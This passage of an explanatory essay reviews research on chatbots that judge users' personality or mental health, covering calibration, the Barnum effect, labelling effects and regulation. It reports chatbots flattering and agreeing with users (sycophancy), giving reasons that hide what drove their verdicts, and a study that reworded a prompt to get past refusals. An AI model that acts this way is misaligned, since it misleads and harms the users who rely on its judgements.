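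The study tests whether confidence rises and falls with accuracy, which is the minimum a user would need. It doesn't measure calibration in the strict sense, because a trait score has no clear point at which it becomes "right". The prompt required a number for every trait, with no option to decline. The study used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so newer models may do better.

### Whether newer models hold back

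Doubt is only useful if it affects what the model does. Suppose a correct verdict is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs 4 and declining costs nothing. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering is worth

*p* − 4(1 − *p*)

on average, which is above zero only if *p* is more than 80%. A model that is 60% sure should decline or ask for more information. According to *I-CALM* (2026), recent evidence suggests that models may fail to turn their stated confidence into this kind of decision.

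Some models abstain from answering far more often than others. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes an experiment in which models answered general questions and later had the option to abstain. On one set of questions, their accuracy ranged only from 54% to 65%, but their abstention rates ranged from 9% to 72%. Every model abstained more often on questions it had got wrong, but some answered almost everything, so a user can't assume that a chatbot's answer is well founded.

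These tests use questions whose answers researchers can check. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) warns that models may behave differently in dialogue, where the boundary between right and wrong answers is less clear. A personality reading is an extreme case, since most users have no questionnaire score to compare it with.

There is little direct evidence from psychology. In the study of the seven Polish life stories, only the clinicians said they lacked the information for a diagnosis. The psychiatric intake study showed that training can make a model gather more information before it judges, but the model it trained was a research system.

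Some models refuse psychological assessments, so Di Cursi and colleagues had to reword their prompt. But a refusal that depends on the wording of the request isn't a judgement about the evidence. The same model could refuse to assess 200 pages of diaries, then score a single tweet after a small change to the prompt.

### Why a good explanation is weak evidence

A chatbot usually gives reasons for its verdict, and these can make it look as though it weighed the evidence first, even if they played no part in the verdict. A language model writes its answer in order, so if the score comes first, the explanation can't have influenced it. The model then writes reasons that fit that score, and it would have written different ones if random sampling had produced a different score.

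The diary entry about the team dinner could support either a low or a high rating for extraversion. A model that rated the writer low could quote "I'd been dreading it all week", and one that rated them high could quote "I was still there when they stacked the chairs". Both quotations are in the entry, and both explanations would sound sensible.

The reasoning a model writes before giving a score can influence that score but may omit other important influences on it. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) cites a paper on this problem, *Language models don't always say what they think* (2023). In one of that paper's experiments, the researchers arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. Models then chose A more often on new questions and gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern.

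Quotations from a user's own messages are especially persuasive because the user knows they are real. But if only 1% of a user's 2,000 messages sound anxious, a model could still quote 20 anxious messages and call the user anxious. To judge that claim, the user would need to know how many of their messages don't sound anxious, and how often other people write messages that do.

*Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows how such a selection can arise. The system used OpenAI's o1 model to score 20 people's communication styles from transcripts of their work meetings and group chats. For each feature, such as talkativeness, the researchers instructed the model to find two to five examples of the person showing it. A model given this instruction will look for talkative moments even in the transcripts of a quiet person. If the model found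 no evidence, the system assigned a default score that treated the behaviour as absent. A person who jokes only outside those meetings and chats could therefore get a low score for humour.

The quotations also helped participants spot places where the system had mischaracterised them, because they could compare the evidence with their own memories. Some participants changed their ratings of themselves after seeing the evidence. They may have learned something or simply been persuaded. The model overrated socially desirable traits, so at least some of its influence probably led people to see themselves too favourably.

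In Yun, Su and Wang's *AI and My Values* (2026), 20 people texted a chatbot for a month, then examined what it had inferred about their values and how it explained those inferences. Thirteen were convinced afterward that AI can understand human values. The model's predictions of their questionnaire answers were moderately accurate, but it overestimated how much people valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. The researchers warn that people can rely too heavily on the explanations.

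An explanation can persuade people even when it is dishonest. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive AI explanations were more persuasive than accurate ones and increased belief in false news. Models can also produce psychological language from text unrelated to psychology. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* describes a study in which GPT-4 wrote items resembling a personality questionnaire after researchers gave it a Bosch oven manual.

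### Forer's class and the Barnum effect

The *Barnum effect* is people's tendency to believe that vague and often flattering descriptions apply specifically to them. Psychologists named it after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, who aimed to offer something for everybody.

The classic demonstration is Forer's *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). Forer gave 39 students in an introductory psychology class a form that asked about things like hobbies, reading and secret hopes. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches all contained the same 13 statements, most of them from an astrology book Forer had found at a newsstand. Forer used a quiz that day as an excuse to seat the students too far apart to see one another's sheets.

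The 39 students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 to 5. The average rating was 4.26, and 34 students gave it a 4 or 5. On average, they marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. All but one accepted "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", and 34 accepted a statement that they were sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. Only 12 accepted that they had unrealistic aspirations.

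The students had good reason to accept most of these statements, which were probably true of them. Their mistake was to conclude that the test worked. All but one rated the test 4 or 5, and those ratings had no significant relation to how many statements a student had accepted. The most critical student accepted only five statements and rated the sketch 2, but still rated the test 4.

Forer then told the class about the trick. Three weeks later, 32 of the students tried to recall their ratings. Sixteen of them had given the sketch a 5, but only eight remembered doing so. People may therefore underestimate how convincing they once found an uninformative sketch.

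Forer's demonstration had no comparison group, but the effect is easy to reproduce. *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024) reports that 2,269 psychology students took a fake online test before their first course on psychological measurement. Afterwards, 85% rated its effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% would have been willing to use it as psychologists.

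Dickson and Kelly (1985) reviewed decades of such experiments in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* and concluded that people accept a description more readily if it is favourable and if someone tells them it is specifically for them. A chatbot's reading usually meets both conditions, because it addresses the user directly, draws on their messages and, as several of the scoring studies found, is often too flattering.

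### When people rate what AI tells them about themselves

People often rate a model's inferences about them as accurate. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), people judged 77.2% of the inferences a model drew from their chat histories to be accurate. Participants in *Behavior Latticing* (2026) generally agreed that a system's "insights" about them were accurate, and one compared reading them to looking in a mirror. The inferences may well have been good, but we can't tell from the ratings unless people also rate inferences about someone else.

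Some people are more ready than others to agree with a description of themselves. In the study by Matšenas and colleagues, participants who found their questionnaire profile accurate also tended to find the chatbot's profile accurate, although the scores in the two profiles often differed.

People can find a prediction about themselves convincing even when it has no basis. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, gave 238 people made-up predictions about how they would invest, attributed to AI, astrology or personality psychology. Women with a bachelor's degree, the reference group in the analysis, rated the validity of favourable predictions attributed to AI at an estimated 5.1 out of 7. Predictions attributed to astrology scored 0.66 points lower, while those attributed to personality psychology scored about the same as those attributed to AI. Unfavourable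 predictions scored 1.19 points lower than favourable ones, whatever the supposed source. People who believed the AI predictions also tended to believe the astrological ones, and analytic thinkers were not clearly less likely to believe the predictions.

Lin and colleagues found similar enthusiasm outside the laboratory in 1,045 Chinese social media posts about fortune-telling with chatbots, which often relies on little more than a birth date and time. About 61% of the posts were positive and 6% were negative. Many of the positive posts praised the accuracy of the predictions. People whose readings were wrong may be less likely to post about them, and some of the praise was joking, so these figures don't measure how often readings convince people. But a birth date is almost useless for judging someone's character, so any accuracy must have come from luck, general statements or details the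 user had supplied.

A better test includes a *foil*, a description that doesn't belong to the reader. In a study by Harris and Greene, reviewed by Dickson and Kelly, students rated a profile based on their real test scores, one with those scores reversed, and a generic one. They rated the generic profile as more accurate than the real one but less individual, so when asked directly, they could tell that a description fitted them without being unique to them.

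People can find it hard to recognize their own personality profile. In another experiment in the review, advanced psychology students could tell their real profile from its opposite, but one group of second-year students could not. A second group of second-year students could, so the ability probably exists but is weak.

There is little evidence of this kind for language models. In *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts* (2024), 23 middle-school-age learners chose between their true profile and the opposite one, and 14 chose correctly, which isn't significantly better than guessing. With so few learners, the true success rate could be from about 41% to 78%. Adults might also do better with a detailed personality reading.

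### Which sentences could be wrong

Suppose a chatbot gave the author of the diary entry this invented reading:

> You enjoy company, but you need time alone to recharge. You are harder on yourself than people realise. You have potential you haven't fully used. You rewrote your to-do list on Friday because you were anxious. You would score higher on neuroticism than most people your age. Your friends would say you are usually late.

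| Claim | Could it be wrong about the reader? |
|---|---|
| Enjoys company but needs time alone | Hardly. It covers both sociable and solitary people, and most people are some of each. |
| Harder on themselves than people realise | Hardly. Almost everyone is self-critical at times, and if friends disagree, that only shows that they haven't realised. |
| Has unused potential | No. Nothing the reader has done could show that they have used all of it. |
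| Rewrote the list because of anxiety | Partly. The list comes straight from the diary, but the writer said that the old one was a mess, so anxiety may not be the reason. |
| Scores higher on neuroticism than most people | Yes. A questionnaire could contradict it. |
| Friends would say they are usually late | Yes. The friends could disagree. |

The claims about neuroticism and lateness are the most informative because they rule something out, but they also make the reading more likely to contain a mistake. If claims are independent, six vague ones that are each true of 95% of people will all be true of about 74% of readers (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). Six specific claims that each have a 65% chance of being right will all be right for only about 8% (0.65⁶ ≈ 0.08). The vague reading will usually seem more accurate, even though it contains almost no information about the reader.

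The sentence about the list misleads in a different way. It feels personal because it mentions something the reader did, but the reader supplied that fact to the model. A fair test with a foil would have to remove such details, because people could recognise their own reading from the mentions of Friday and the list. Two friends could try this by having a chatbot write a reading of each of them, deleting names and events, and seeing whether each can pick out their own. One correct choice would prove little, because a guess would be right half the time.

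### Why feeling understood cannot validate a verdict

The feeling of being understood is evidence for a reading only if accurate readings produce it more often than generic ones do. Suppose an accurate reading feels right to 90% of people and a generic one to 85%. Someone who thought a reading had a 50% chance of being accurate should raise that to only 51% when it feels right (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.85)). If generic profiles feel more accurate than real ones, as in Harris and Greene's study, feeling strongly understood should count slightly against the reading.

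People can also reject an accurate verdict because it feels wrong. They compare a description with their existing view of themselves, so they are least able to check the traits they don't see in themselves. Someone who often snaps at colleagues but thinks of themselves as patient would probably find "you can be hostile" wrong and "you care deeply about other people" right.

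## What a verdict does to the person who receives it

A verdict can change how people see themselves whether or not it is right. Suppose a chatbot tells the author of the diary entry that they probably have social anxiety disorder. They might remember the team dinner as worse than it was, start watching for nerves before meetings, or turn down the next invitation because they now think of themselves as anxious. They might see a doctor, or decide that nothing can help. They might also become surer of the diagnosis and go back to the chatbot to ask what else the disorder explains.

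No published experiment appears to have given people a personality reading or a diagnosis from a language model and then measured their self-image days or weeks later. Some participants in the small ASPECT study changed their self-ratings, but those changes may not have lasted. Most of the useful evidence is from older experiments in which the verdict came from a fake test, a computer program or a workshop.

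### How a verdict changes memories

People can accept a false account of their own symptoms soon after describing those symptoms themselves. In *Worsening of Self-Reported Symptoms Through Suggestive Feedback*, Van Helvoort, Otgaar and Merckelbach (2020) had 80 students rate how often they experienced 39 everyday symptoms, such as tension and sleepiness, from 0 (never) to 5 (very often). A computer program then showed each student their scores for six of the symptoms. Four scores were correct, but the researchers had raised the other two by two points each.

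To avoid pressuring students, the experimenters presented the program as a trial run and encouraged them to object, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Misleading Feedback Could Make Psychological Symptoms Worse*. Even so, 49 students accepted both false scores, and 35 of those wrote explanations that fitted the false scores instead of their own answers. (The paper gives the 49 as 66%, which implies a total of 74 students.) When these students filled in the checklist again, their ratings rose sharply for the two inflated symptoms and only moderately for the others.

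A label can have a similar effect. In two experiments, Lebowitz and Ahn (2017), in *Testing Positive for a Genetic Predisposition to Depression Magnifies Retrospective Memory*, gave 887 American adults a sham genetic test. They told a randomly chosen group that it had a raised genetic risk of depression, and told the other participants that they didn't, or that they had a raised risk of a different disorder. Everyone then rated their depression symptoms over the previous two weeks.

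Those two weeks were already over, so the test result couldn't have changed what happened in them. But people who believed they had the risk reported more symptoms, scoring 13.9 on average, compared with 11.1 for those who believed they didn't have it (Kaya, Savitskaya and Bloom, 2025, *Genetic testing for susceptibility to major depressive disorder*). Mild depression starts at 14 on the standard questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 63, but the researchers used a modified version, so that cut-off is only a rough guide. People told they were at risk of high blood pressure also reported fewer symptoms than those who believed they were at risk of depression, so bad news in general can't explain the difference.

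The experiment can't show whether people's memories changed or only their descriptions. Either way, if someone asks a chatbot "am I depressed?", gets a yes and then fills in the PHQ-9 to check, the yes may raise their score, which will then seem to confirm the chatbot's answer. Kaya and colleagues suggest that clinicians ask about symptoms before they disclose a genetic result. By the same reasoning, a chatbot user should fill in the questionnaire before asking the chatbot.

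*Effects of genetic information on memory for severity of depressive symptoms* (Ahn, Bitran and Lebowitz, 2020) reports three experiments in which people read about a mildly depressed character and then about someone with worse symptoms. They more often attributed the worse symptoms to the first character if they had read that this character was genetically predisposed to depression. Practising clinicians with master's-level training made the same mistake.

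People's existing beliefs about themselves also seem to affect what they remember. In *Self verifying depression in retrospect*, 665 people did a sham task that could supposedly detect a brain type that causes depression. The more depressed participants misremembered the task in ways that suggested they had that brain type, while the less depressed ones erred in the opposite direction. A chatbot's verdict may therefore change memories most in people who already half believe it.

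There is less evidence about software that judges people's moods. In *Dice in the Black Box* (2018), participants wrote while an "E-meter" appeared to rate the mood of their writing, but the ratings were random. Many participants tested the meter by changing what they wrote, yet still found it slightly accurate, and many made excuses for its errors. One rated their own writing a 3, got a 1 from the meter, and explained that they weren't in a great mood, whatever the writing suggested.

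*Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) compares chatbots to a diary, which helps people form a story about themselves by writing it down. A chatbot also asks questions and offers interpretations, so it can shape the story much as a friend would. The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how often this happens or how much of the story changes.

### Watching for symptoms and acting the part

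The philosopher Ian Hacking gave the best-known account of how labels change people. Unlike metals, people can learn how they have been classified and respond to it. They may see their past differently, behave differently, or join others with the same label. Experts then observe the changed people and may revise their description of the category to fit. Hacking called these *looping effects*, and *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) warns clinicians to consider them before making "AI psychosis" a diagnosis.

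Hacking's main example was multiple personality. In the early 1970s, a typical patient had two or three personalities. As the diagnosis became better known, patients began to report more than a dozen, and experts came to see large numbers as normal for the disorder. In his view, the diagnosis gave unhappy people a way to be unhappy that others would recognise, but he didn't think they were faking or that their distress was unreal.

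No experiment can test all of a loop like that, because it takes years and involves whole institutions, but one can test whether learning about a label leads people to apply it to themselves. *Inform and do no harm* (Sandra, Segal and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment with 215 adults aged 18 to 25 who had no psychiatric diagnosis and didn't score high on an ADHD screening questionnaire. In small groups, they attended a half-hour workshop on sleep, one on ADHD, or the ADHD workshop with a ten-minute lesson beforehand and a different writing exercise afterwards. The lesson covered the *nocebo effect*, in which expecting to be ill leads people to notice symptoms or misinterpret normal experiences as symptoms.

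Participants rated the statement "I believe I have ADHD" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows how many gave it 3 or more.

| Workshop | Before | Straight after | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 28% | 58% | 52% |
| ADHD with the nocebo lesson | 26% | 41% | 35% |
| Sleep | 29% | 27% | 30% |

A score of 3 is the midpoint, so the 58% includes people who were undecided. Some participants may also have had ADHD, because the researchers excluded only people who scored 18 or more on the questionnaire, and its cut-off for being at risk is 14. But random assignment should have spread those people across the groups, so their presence can't easily explain why belief doubled in one group and barely changed in another.

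Participants' reports of ADHD symptoms didn't increase over the week, and those with more symptoms at the start were no more likely to change their minds. The workshop seems to have changed how people interpreted their ordinary lapses without making those lapses more frequent. However, Sandra and colleagues had shortened the period covered by the symptom questionnaire from six months to one week, which may have made it less able to detect a change.

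Nobody in the workshop told participants that they had ADHD. A chatbot's verdict is about the user personally, so it could have a stronger effect than the workshop did, though the effect could be weaker if the chatbot mentions other explanations, as the nocebo lesson did. At the end of the workshop, participants wrote about whether they related to the symptoms and whether these might mean that they had ADHD. Many chatbot conversations will include similar questions.

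There is little evidence that people start to behave in line with the verdict they receive. *Label matters* traces the idea to a widely criticised theory, popular in the 1970s and 1980s, which held that people labelled mentally ill adopt the role and build an identity around it. *Self-Diagnosis of Mental Disorders*, a study of attitudes on Reddit, quotes an adolescent who began by pretending to have dissociative identity disorder, the current name for multiple personality. After a while they "genuinely believed" they had it, and their social and academic life fell apart. This single account shows that it can happen but not how often, and it doesn't involve a chatbot.

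### Relief, treatment and a weaker sense of control

Many people are glad to have a label. Kaya and colleagues review interviews in which patients with depression said that a biological explanation had eased their shame and self-blame. Some patients who took part in genetic research found it easier to talk about their depression and ask for help, and their families became more accepting.

People can welcome a verdict that also distresses them. In one study in the review, participants could find out which version they had of a gene that researchers at the time linked to depression. Two thirds asked to know. Of those who found out, 92% were pleased and none regretted it. But people with the supposedly riskiest version thought themselves more likely to become depressed and reported more distress, and the difference was still there three months later. More recent research suggests that the link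 between the gene and depression was a false positive, in which case these people were responding to a result that was almost useless for predicting their risk.

Experiments give less support than interviews to the idea that a label reduces self-blame. Kemp, Lickel and Deacon (2014), in *Effects of a chemical imbalance causal explanation on individuals' perceptions*, gave people with past or current depression a bogus biological test. Those who were told that a chemical imbalance had caused their symptoms blamed themselves no less than the others. They were also more pessimistic about recovery and less confident that they could manage low moods, and they saw medication as more credible than psychotherapy. The interviewees may have felt real relief, but they were looking back on an explanation they had already accepted, and the interviews had no comparison group.

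Telling someone they have a chemical imbalance, though, makes a claim about causes that "this sounds like depression" does not. *Effects of diagnostic labels on perceptions of marginal cases of mental ill-health* (Altmann, Fleischer and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing the label alone. In two experiments, with 261 and 684 participants, people read descriptions of someone with mild problems and judged that person. When the description included a diagnostic label, participants were more likely to think that the person needed professional treatment. There was some evidence that they also felt more empathy and were more willing to make allowances at work, school and home. But they tended to think the person had less control over the problem and was less likely to recover. The participants were judging strangers, so the results may not apply to how people judge themselves.

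A weaker sense of control could matter in itself. *Emotion Controllability Beliefs and Young People's Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* reviews 18 studies of depression and finds fewer symptoms among young people who believe they can control their emotions. Most of the correlations were weak to moderate, and part of the link may run the other way, since depression can make feelings seem uncontrollable. Information can undo some of the pessimism. In the experiments that Kaya and colleagues review, a short video explaining that genes don't fix a person's future raised confidence and hope, and the benefit was still measurable six weeks later. The video did not remove the effect on how people remembered their symptoms.

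Labels can also lead people to seek treatment, but not necessarily the people who need it most. *Testing the diagnostic expansion hypothesis with a population-based survey* asked Australians about imaginary cases. When the person described was currently well but had a personal or family history of depression, respondents who labelled the case as depression were more likely to say they would seek professional help. When the case described major depression, the label made no significant difference, perhaps because serious symptoms are reason enough to seek help. These findings are correlational and concern people's intentions rather than whether they actually sought help.

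*Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* analyses the most relevant trial. Its participants were undiagnosed and untreated, and their answers to an online questionnaire indicated at least moderate depression. They received standard automated feedback on their result, automated feedback tailored to them, or no feedback. Almost 40% were false positives, but in every group fewer than 5% later received a wrong diagnosis and fewer than 9% received unsuitable treatment. Neither kind of feedback made people's depression worse on average.

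The trial did find that, a month later, suicidal thoughts had worsened more often among people who got the standard feedback than among those who got none. The trial measured several outcomes, so this may be a chance result, but suicidal thoughts are serious enough that a developer shouldn't ignore it.

Much less is known about whether a reassuring verdict keeps people from seeking care. In a survey that Kaya and colleagues review, 57.5% of respondents said that a hypothetical low-risk genetic result would make them consider themselves resilient to depression, whatever happened in their lives. A chatbot's false reassurance could plausibly pose a risk too, especially as GPT-4 gave low scores to people whose depression was severe, but no study has followed users who were wrongly reassured.

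### How agreement makes people surer

The best evidence from AI use concerns people's certainty, although it comes from quarrels, not diagnoses. In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the narrator in a conflict where Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either treated their actions as justified or disapproved of them.

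After the live chat, people who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. They were also 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where agreement raised people's sense of being right by 43% to 62% and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 21% to 28%. In letters to the other person, half of those who had received agreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest. People also trusted the agreeable version more and were more inclined to use it again.

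The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared both kinds of chatbot with no chatbot at all. An ordinary chat, if anything, weakened people's confidence in the decision they were already leaning towards, while a sycophantic chat strengthened it, so agreement alone can apparently make people surer.

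Some of this probably carries over to self-diagnosis. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were swayed just as much when they knew the reply came from an AI as when they thought a person had written it. Whether the tone was friendly or neutral made no difference either. The effect was stronger among people who saw the adviser as objective, and a diagnosis sounds more objective than an opinion about who was rude to whom.

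Nearly everyone wants to be in the right, though, whereas someone who asks about a disorder may be hoping to hear that they are fine. Someone who becomes surer that they have ADHD may also go to a doctor, who can correct the mistake, while a person who feels surer they were right may never apologise. And the experiments measured people's feelings and intentions straight after a single exchange, whereas a self-diagnosis can last for years.

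The two situations overlap when someone uses a diagnosis to explain a quarrel. "I only snapped because of my ADHD" may be true, but it makes an apology seem less necessary. A chatbot that accepts the label and the excuse could have both effects at once, though no experiment has tested this.

### The proposed feedback loop

Repeated conversations may affect a user more than a single one. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues propose in *Technological folie à deux* (2025) that a user and a chatbot can take turns strengthening the same belief. A user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot supports it because its training rewarded agreeable answers. The user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and states the belief more firmly. The chatbot's next answer draws on that firmer statement, so it is likely to be even more supportive. If the user also grows attached to the chatbot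 and sees less of other people, fewer people are around to disagree.

*Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce. The researchers expect the danger to be greatest for people with a mental illness, such as those with psychosis, who tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence. But they think subtler versions could affect anyone. These could start with an ordinary belief, such as "I think I have ADHD."

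They tested the idea only in simulations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. The user began by saying that colleagues had left them out of a lunch, perhaps on purpose. A third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. Across 300 ten-turn conversations, a more paranoid message from the user predicted a more paranoid reply from the chatbot (a coefficient of .450), and a more paranoid message from the chatbot predicted a more paranoid reply from the user (.374).

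If both coefficients are in rating points, an extra point of paranoia from the user adds 0.45 points to the chatbot's reply, which then adds about 0.17 points to the user's next message (.450 × .374). By itself, an effect of that size would die out after a few turns. Paranoia keeps rising only if enough of it also carries over from each speaker's own earlier messages, or if something else pushes it up. The simulation shows that copies of GPT-4o-mini adapt to each other's paranoia, but unlike real users, the copies didn't sleep, talk to friends or get bored.

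*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) also relies on simulation, but tests whether the spiral requires faulty reasoning. Its simulated user updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and can still spiral into false ones. A chatbot could mislead a careful user this way without saying anything false. As a simplified example, suppose a user thinks they have a 20% chance of having ADHD, or odds of 1 to 4. The chatbot mentions four true facts that fit ADHD, and the user multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each. The odds rise to about 5 to 4, or 56%. If the chatbot left out four equally strong facts that count against ADHD, the chance should have stayed at 20%. A user who knew how the chatbot selected its facts could correct for this, but users have no easy way to find out.

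*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the comparison with folie à deux, in which a person with a psychotic illness passes a delusion on to someone else. A chatbot has no illness to pass on. The paper also points out that, without systematic research, nobody knows what most of the people in the reported cases are suffering from. Dohnány and colleagues say they use words like "delusion" only as shorthand when they describe chatbots, and call many aspects of their proposal speculative. The second objection is more serious, because the loop can work without a deluded chatbot as long as the chatbot adapts to the user.

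### Warning labels

One proposed remedy is to tell users that chatbots tend to agree with them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with 2,610 people. Everyone discussed a real conflict with the same sycophantic version of GPT-4o for eight turns. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner above the chat throughout, which took one of three forms:

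- a statement that the chatbot is an AI and not a human
- a warning that it may agree with users even when they are wrong
- the same warning, plus a statement that this has harmed people's relationships and wellbeing

The first banner had no detectable effect. Both stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But people felt just as understood and cared for as without a label, and neither warning clearly changed how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

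The study can't exclude a small benefit from the stronger warnings on people's sense of being right. The researchers had decided in advance to count a label as ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations, and on this measure the data allowed for an improvement of up to about 0.20. But in the live chats by Cheng and colleagues, the agreeable and disapproving versions differed by about 0.6 standard deviations, judging by the number of participants and the width of the confidence interval. The best estimate for the strongest warning, 0.09, would offset only about a seventh of that difference, and 0.20 would offset about a third.

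Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings affect what people think of the chatbot, while the chatbot's agreement influences people by making them feel understood. People may also accept that flattery sways others without believing that it sways them. Either explanation could apply when a chatbot agrees with a self-diagnosis, but the study didn't test that situation.

The nocebo lesson worked much better than these banners, although the two studies measured different things. In the lesson's writing exercise, participants looked for other explanations of their own, and Sandra and colleagues suggest adapting this exercise for chatbots. Before giving an opinion, for instance, a chatbot could ask a user who suspects ADHD what else might explain their missed deadlines.

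### Questionnaires and referrals

A chatbot could also offer a validated questionnaire instead of a verdict. The questionnaire gives the user a score with a known meaning and covers symptoms the user left out. But many people who screen positive don't have the disorder, so the chatbot needs to explain that a positive result is only a reason to get an assessment.

A referral brings in someone who can ask about childhood, other causes and past episodes. Few participants in the depression trial were wrongly diagnosed or treated, which suggests that this step matters, although many may never have seen a doctor. A referral is less helpful to people who can't afford an appointment or face a long wait, which may be why they are using a chatbot.

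Dohnány and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask patients whether a chatbot has confirmed experiences or beliefs that other people questioned, and how that affected their confidence. A chatbot's diagnosis may also change how a patient describes their symptoms, so clinicians would do well to ask what the patient had noticed before consulting the chatbot.

### Rules on AI diagnosis

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. A chatbot marketed as a general assistant usually does not meet this definition, even if many of its users ask it for a diagnosis. Dohnány and colleagues identify the same gap in the rules on medical software. When an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025, the agency had not authorised any generative AI device for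 that use.

Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that reserves therapy for licensed professionals and defines therapy to include diagnosing mental health problems. They may use AI for administrative work but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own. A Nevada law from the same year prohibits companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. These laws clearly cover a product sold as an AI therapist, but it is less clear how they apply to a general chatbot that answers "do I have ADHD?", because the company doesn't present the answer as therapy.

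Other rules require disclosure. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it was a person. A similar banner had no detectable effect in the warning-label experiment. The disclosure may still prevent some people from mistaking a chatbot for a human, but it probably won't make them more sceptical of a diagnosis. The European Union's AI Act has a similar disclosure rule and, as Dohnány and colleagues summarise it, also requires developers of general-purpose systems to test their models and track serious incidents.

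The usage policy OpenAI published in October 2025 prohibits using its services for tailored medical advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A policy like this governs what customers may do with the model, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will decline to answer when a user asks whether they are bipolar.

Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require sycophancy tests before a model is released, because they doubt that competition will solve the problem. Their participants preferred the chatbot that agreed with them, so a company that made its chatbot disagree more often could lose users to competitors.
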